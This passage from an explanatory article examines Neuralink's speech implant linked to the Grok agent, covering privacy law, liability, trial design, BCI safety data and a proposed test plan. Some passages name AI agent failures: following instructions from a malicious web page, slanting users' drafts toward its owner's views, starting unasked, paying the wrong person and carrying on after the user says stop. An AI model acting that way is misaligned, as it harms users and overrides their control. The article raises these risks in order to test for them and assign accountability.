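These laws would do little for Shock during the trial because California and Colorado exempt data from clinical research that follows federal rules for protecting participants. His protection comes mainly from those rules, the consent form and, for records held by the hospital, the federal medical privacy law, HIPAA. The state laws would matter much more if Neuralink began selling the device. Colorado generally requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, while California mostly lets people limit some uses afterwards.

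In September 2025, three US senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural and related data and where current law falls short. Its sponsors included related data because eye movements or heart rate can also reveal something about a person's mental state. The bill as introduced would not itself give users new privacy rights.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought. Its scope is wider than that of the state laws and includes non-neural data from which someone could infer a mental state, so decoded text fits more easily within its aims. But it isn't binding, and it has especially little weight in the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

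### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

Suppose Shock asks Grok to order fifteen boxes of a liquid food, the decoder outputs "fifty", and Grok buys fifty boxes that he can't return. The shop will probably hold Shock responsible first, since the order came from his account. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions.

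The same law sometimes frees people from a mistake they make while dealing with a shop's automated system, but only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it and they report it promptly. Most online shops display the basket before payment. If Grok clicked through that page without showing it to Shock, the shop could still argue that it had offered a chance to correct the mistake.

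Bank transfers are riskier. Federal rules limit what consumers lose when somebody moves money from their account without permission. This protection generally doesn't apply if the consumer gave that person the means of access and hadn't yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. How this exception applies to AI agents is unsettled, so a user who gives an agent his bank password could lose protection he would have had against a thief.

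Shock might then try to recover his loss from Neuralink or SpaceXAI. Neuralink would be the obvious target if the decoder made the mistake and the software gave him no chance to see it. SpaceXAI would be a better target if the request was right and Grok bought the wrong product or followed instructions from a malicious web page. In the example of the fifty boxes, each company could blame the other. Neuralink could argue that a sensible agent would question such a large order, while SpaceXAI could argue that it received a clear request for fifty.

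A consent form can't release Neuralink from liability for negligence, because federal rules forbid asking trial participants to waive negligence claims. In its defence, the company could still show that it warned Shock about decoding errors. It could also cite rulings by some US courts that blocked certain state-law claims over investigational devices. SpaceXAI could cite its advice not to use Grok for high-stakes decisions without human oversight. Both companies would have a much better case if Shock had seen "50 boxes" on the screen and approved it.

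Responsibility for a harm should fall on those able to prevent it. Neuralink can test the decoder, SpaceXAI can make the agent more careful, and Shock can reject an order he doesn't want if someone shows it to him in time. Smith's willingness to answer for his words deserves respect, and so would Shock's willingness to answer for orders he has approved. But it would be unfair to hold Shock responsible for an order he never saw, or for one he tried to cancel but couldn't because the decoder misread him.

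Musk's control of both companies doesn't merge their legal duties, because a court would normally treat them as separate businesses. But his control does change their incentives. Two unrelated suppliers in a dispute each have a good reason to produce records showing that the other was at fault. Companies with the same controlling owner may prefer to settle quietly, and the public would learn less about what went wrong.

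Tangermann asks whether Musk could influence Smith's answers, since Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot's maker and the network where Smith posts. Tangermann offers no evidence that he has. But in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison showed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial subjects, and xAI then changed the model's instructions. A model that favoured its owner's opinions could introduce them into a user's drafts without anyone intending it. The risk is greatest when the user is describing a Neuralink product.

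Neuralink could reduce these conflicts by letting participants choose another company's agent, which would require no change to the implant. The hospital running the trial could also keep a copy of the agent's log, with the participant's permission, and let the participant control it. If an order went wrong, Shock would then have evidence that didn't depend on either of Musk's companies.

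## Testing whether the system works

Neuralink has shown that a request can get from Kenneth Shock's brain to Grok, but not how often this works. By early December 2026, the only public evidence for the Grok link was the company's posts and an edited video with one named user, and Neuralink had published no trial of it. Its speech figures have slightly better support, because the leader of the VOICE study presented them at a conference. But they come from one participant, and IT之家 notes that the company has not published a full paper. On 1 December The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of Neuralink, was still asking for the promised paper on the company's human trials.

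In late November, after the video, the FDA let Neuralink start LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, but Neuralink did not announce how many people will take part or for how long, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. A weaker source, AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), describes a test of device control by imagined hand movements, with checks for up to 24 months. If that is right, LINK will test the neural cursor, not speech or Grok.

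### How little a clean demonstration proves

A company chooses which attempt to put in a video. If the Grok link failed half the time, five attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.5⁵), and a video of that success would look the same as one from a system that never fails.

A complete record of attempts would be much better evidence, but it has to be long. Suppose all of n attempts succeed. To find how high the failure rate p could still be, statisticians look for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

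(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The table applies it to a user who makes ten requests a day. The first three rows use the exact equation, because the shortcut is too rough for short runs.

| Attempts, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures a week at that rate |
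|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67 |
| 10 | 26% | 18 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 |
| 100 | 3% | 2 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.07 |

A hundred attempts without a failure would be impressive but still compatible with two failures a week. That might be acceptable for playing videos, but not for making payments. A single failure in the hundred would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 3% to about 4.7%.

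The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts on the same afternoon aren't. They share the same decoder settings, the same signal quality and the same more or less tired user. A standard correction replaces n with a smaller effective number:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of attempts per day and r is how strongly results on the same day resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If r is 0.1, a hundred attempts over five days, at 20 a day, are equivalent to only about 34 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 9%. Spread over 50 days, at two a day, they are equivalent to 91. A tester who wants to know how well the system will work in ordinary life should therefore prefer a few requests a day for weeks to many requests in a single visit.

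### What the VOICE study measures

VOICE, the trial Shock is in, is an early feasibility study with a target of six participants. A copy of its registry entry (NCT07224256) at Syfrah (2025) lists one hospital, the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. All participants receive the implant, and there is no comparison group.

The two primary measures are the proportion of participants who have a medical problem related to the device and the proportion who have one related to the surgery, both counted at the 12-month visit. The secondary measures extend both counts to 48 months and add the "preliminary efficacy" of the surgical robot and of the implant. The implant's efficacy includes speech performance. The registry copy sets no target for speed or accuracy and doesn't mention an AI agent.

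According to FDAAA TrialsTracker, Neuralink must report results by 31 October 2029, a year after the study's listed completion in October 2028. The 2028 date is probably when the last 12-month visit takes place rather than when the study ends, because the registry copy lists follow-up until October 2031. According to the same copy, Neuralink will not share individual participants' data, so outsiders may see only totals.

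Six participants are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If none of them had a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 39%.

Success on these measures would also not show whether the Grok link is safe. Even if all six people went a year without a medical complication and the decoder got 98% of their words right, Grok could still start without being asked three times a day, pay the wrong person and carry on while the user tried to stop it. A wrong payment is not a medical complication, and the word error rate measures only mistakes in the text, not what the agent does with it.

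VOICE could also fail to show whether the agent is useful. A participant might happily talk through the implant for four years and never use Grok because asking his wife is quicker. An infection after surgery would count against the implant in VOICE but would have nothing to do with how well the agent works. Testing the agent requires separate measures, either in VOICE or in another study.

### Neuralink's safety record in people

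The FDA rejected Neuralink's first application for human trials in 2022 over safety concerns. The company addressed them and began implanting people in 2024, according to a Reuters story on Radio USA, and has reported no serious harm since. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports no serious adverse events among 21 participants in January 2026. By late November, more than 30 people had taken part.

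The Reuters story uses a narrower wording, "zero serious device-related adverse events". Serious events are those with outcomes such as hospitalisation, disability or death, so the phrase excludes milder problems. It may also exclude complications of the surgery, since VOICE counts those separately. LatestLY may have shortened the company's phrase to get its broader version.

Taken at face value, the absence of serious events in 21 people is good news, but the true share of people who would have one could still be as high as 13%. Some of the 21 had only recently left hospital, and Shock received his implant that same month.

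The public record of BrainGate, the university trial that Casey Harrell joined in 2023, is far more detailed. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) summarises the trial's results from 2004 to 2021. Its 14 participants had implants for a total of 12,203 days and experienced 342 adverse events. Researchers attributed 68 of these events to the device, and six of those 68 were serious. About half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the plug that carries wires through the scalp. Neuralink's wireless implant has no plug, so it should avoid many of these skin problems.

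BrainGate averaged one serious device-related event per 5.6 years of implant time. A fair comparison would require Neuralink to publish its total implant time. If its participants had accumulated 20 years, we would expect three or four serious events at BrainGate's rate, so having none would be a strong result. If they had accumulated five years, we would expect about one, and having none could easily be luck.

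A count of serious events also leaves out faults that weaken the device without injuring anyone. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80% to 85% of the electrodes failed in the first recipient. Elon Musk estimated that about 400 of 1,024 were providing signals in the second. These are early figures, and Neuralink may have done much better since. More than 90% of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays still picked up nerve-cell activity after 19 months. Such a fault can become a safety problem for someone who speaks through an implant. Xing and colleagues treat the loss of a function that a person relies on as a safety concern if it could cause real harm or leave them without a backup.

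### Nineteen months at home

Harrell's use of the UC Davis system is the best published example of stronger evidence. The paper by Card and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, covers 19 months, more than 3,800 hours and about 183,000 sentences. On prompted tests, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right.

For about the first nine months after surgery, the participant could use the system only when a researcher was present, and he averaged 3.7 hours a day. Then an amendment to the trial's FDA permission let his trained care partners connect the equipment and start the software themselves. His average rose to 9.5 hours a day, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days. He could have gone back to his head-controlled mouse, which let him type 6.3 words a minute, or to an interpreter who understood his speech. His near-daily use despite these alternatives is better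 evidence that the system is useful than any speed record.

The study is also useful because it includes failures. Harrell rated his own sentences, and only he knew what he had meant. He marked 92% as at least mostly correct once corrections were included. The other 8% or so come to about 14,000 sentences, an average of more than 30 per day of use. That many errors are tolerable in conversation, where he could try again, but an agent that acted on them would be unusable.

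The 99.2% and 92% figures measure different things. The 99.2% is based on words in sentences that researchers chose, from the last three test sessions of 50 to 200 sentences each. The 92% is based on whole sentences of his own over the full period, during which the team replaced the decoder. However, Card and colleagues do say that accuracy was less consistent in free conversation than in prompted sessions.

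The total of 3,800 hours includes time when the system was on but idle. At his average of 56 words a minute, his nearly two million words would take about 580 hours to produce, or 15% of the total. He spent the rest on things like using the cursor, listening and doing nothing. The idle hours would be some of the most valuable for testing false wakes, since a good system should do nothing during them.

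The study covers only one man, which is its largest limitation. The bulky, wired equipment also kept him from using the system outside his home. The team did not measure fatigue systematically, and the paper doesn't report the trial's safety results. Harrell controlled his computer himself, with a cursor and dictated text, so even this study provides no evidence about handing tasks to an agent.

### A test plan for the Grok link

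A test of the Grok link should start with what users want to do. Each participant could list 20 tasks from an ordinary week, such as replying to a relative, finding a programme or reordering groceries. Before anyone tries the tasks, a tester from outside Neuralink would write down what counts as success and add a few tasks where mistakes are likely. One might involve two contacts with similar names. Another might request a product that is out of stock, in which case Grok should ask the user what to do rather than choose a substitute.

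Participants would then do the tasks in several ways:

- Grok, started with the wake phrase.
- The neural cursor, with dictation for text.
- An eye tracker, used to control the computer directly.
- An eye tracker, used to type a request to Grok.
- A carer who does the task on request.

Comparing the implant with typing to Grok through an eye tracker matters because the eye tracker needs no surgery. At the 6.3 words a minute Harrell managed with his head mouse, a ten-word request takes about 95 seconds, compared with 8 seconds at Neuralink's reported speech speed. If Grok then works for five minutes, the implant shortens the whole job by less than a quarter. Without this comparison, researchers could credit the implant with a benefit that comes mostly from the agent. 江流川 similarly argues that patients need to know what a speech implant gains them over existing aids such as eye trackers before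 they accept open brain surgery.

Screen design can determine whether a BCI or an eye tracker performs better. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, a review, describes BCIs as more accurate than eye tracking, but Harrell's results were mixed. Card and colleagues measured how much information he could convey per second by selecting squares on a grid, a score that combines speed with accuracy. On squares 0.77 inches wide, he scored 2.90 bits per second with his neural cursor and 0.80 with his gaze. On squares 1.79 inches wide, he scored 1.67 with the cursor and 2.59 with his gaze. A test that used only large buttons would therefore make the eye tracker look better than it is for ordinary websites.

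Every participant should try every method, in random order and on different days, after enough practice with each. Six people are too few to split into groups, because the groups would differ too much to begin with. If each person does 20 tasks with each of the five methods, that makes 100 runs per person and 600 in total. At ten minutes per run, including rest, each person would need about 17 hours, which is feasible over a couple of months.

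| Measure | How to record it | What a simpler count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | An outsider checks the final state of the computer and accounts against the user's stated aim | Unrequested changes made on the way |
| Time | From the first attempt to speak until the user accepts the result | Repeats, confirmations and repairs |
| Effort | The user's rating after each task, and the number of attempts to speak or select | Tasks that are quick but exhausting |
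| False wakes per day | All unrequested starts over whole waking days | Those that happen during visits, meals and television |
| Harmful acts | Wrong payments, messages, deletions and disclosures, as defined in advance | Near misses that a carer caught |
| Time to stop | From the first visible mistake to the agent's last action | Actions that finish after the user has said "stop" |
| Helpers' interventions | Every time someone restarts, repeats, explains or touches anything | Successes that depended on someone else |

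A study should record any help the user receives, because an engineer in the room can make a prototype look finished. Suppose Grok completes 19 of 20 tasks, but someone has to reconnect the implant or repeat the request in six of those 19. The user then completes only 13 tasks without a helper, so the success rate is 95% with help and 65% without it. The study should report both figures. It should also record how many minutes a carer spends helping, because the agent is partly meant to reduce the need for a carer, even though a carer may well be the fastest way to get a task done.

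The mental effort of using an implant can change a great deal with practice. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review, describes a woman with ALS who used an implant for 262 days and whose effort rating fell from 5 out of 5 to 2.8. Testers should measure effort at the start and again after a few months. A first-week score might overstate the effort the Grok link takes after practice, but it would also show how many people would give up early.

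Measuring false wakes requires running the system all day while the user does other things. If d days pass without one, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/d per day, by the same reasoning as before. Showing that they happen less than once a week would take 21 days without one. Soon after each wake, the user should mark it as wanted or unwanted, and also note any requests that Grok ignored.

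Testing how well the agent can be stopped requires staged mistakes, since waiting for real ones would take too long. With the user's agreement, testers would make the agent start a harmless wrong task, such as filling a dummy shopping basket, at unpredictable moments. They would count the seconds and the agent's actions before it stopped. They should run some tests late in the day, and some with the speech decoder switched off or the implant disconnected.

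The 600 runs would still reveal little about rare harm. Only 120 of them would use the whole chain from implant to agent, and if none of those caused harm, the upper limit on the rate of harmful acts would be 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 requests would take about 3,000 runs without harm, or 300 days at ten requests a day.

The agent receives only text, so engineers can test it without the user. They could set Grok up on a copy of a computer with dummy accounts and give it thousands of decoded sentences, with the decoder's mistakes left in. This would show how often a wrong word leads to a wrong action, but not whether the user would notice in time, so the home tests are still necessary.

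These replays should come first, followed by supervised tests at home on dummy accounts, and then several months of ordinary use. The study should pause after any irreversible harmful act until someone has explained it. Testers would also have to record which decoder, wake-phrase settings and Grok version were running each day. Xing and colleagues recommend recording start and end dates for every version of an implant system, because testers can otherwise blame the wrong version for a problem that appears after an update. Grok changes quickly, so a good result in March may not apply in June. Repeating the replays after each update would take little effort and show whether earlier results still hold.

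### Why one user cannot settle it for others

If Shock made 1,000 requests without a failure, the upper limit on his failure rate would be about 0.3%. But those requests would test the system on only one person with ALS, so they would be weak evidence of whether it suits others. If the link failed on 1% of requests for half of all users and on 20% for the other half, more trials with Shock would measure his own failure rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal that the rate was different for other users.

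The same equation applies to people as to requests. If the system works well for all of six users, it could still work badly for as many as 39% of people. If it works well for all of 30 users, that limit falls to 9.5%, provided those users resemble the people who will later use the system.

Results will probably differ widely between users. Error rates in the inner-speech experiments by Kunz and colleagues ranged from 14% to 33% on the same small vocabulary. Users' conditions will also differ, because VOICE accepts people with ALS, a stroke or a spinal cord injury. A stroke can damage language itself, which ALS often spares, so a decoder might output exactly the words a stroke patient attempted and still not convey what they meant.

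Shock may also be an unusually favourable case. He probably has some hand movement, his wife is often nearby, and the engineers built the features around his comments. VOICE excludes people with a life expectancy below a year, poorly controlled epilepsy or a psychiatric disorder, and those who can't communicate in English, so its results would leave out many people with late-stage ALS.

The evidence on BCIs is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Xing and colleagues cite a count of 165 papers from trials between 1998 and 2023, based on only 67 people with implants. Harrell's results in the 2024 accuracy study, the inner-speech experiments and the home study are all valuable, but they come from one person.

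A study of the Grok link should therefore publish each participant's results separately, including the worst. An average completion rate of 95% could mean that everyone does fairly well, or that five people succeed every time and a sixth fails three tasks in ten. The study should include some people who have no usable hand movement and some whose eye control is failing, and retest everyone every few months, because ALS changes what they can do. Anyone who can't reliably pass the stopping test should use the agent only with someone else present, even if the group's average is high.
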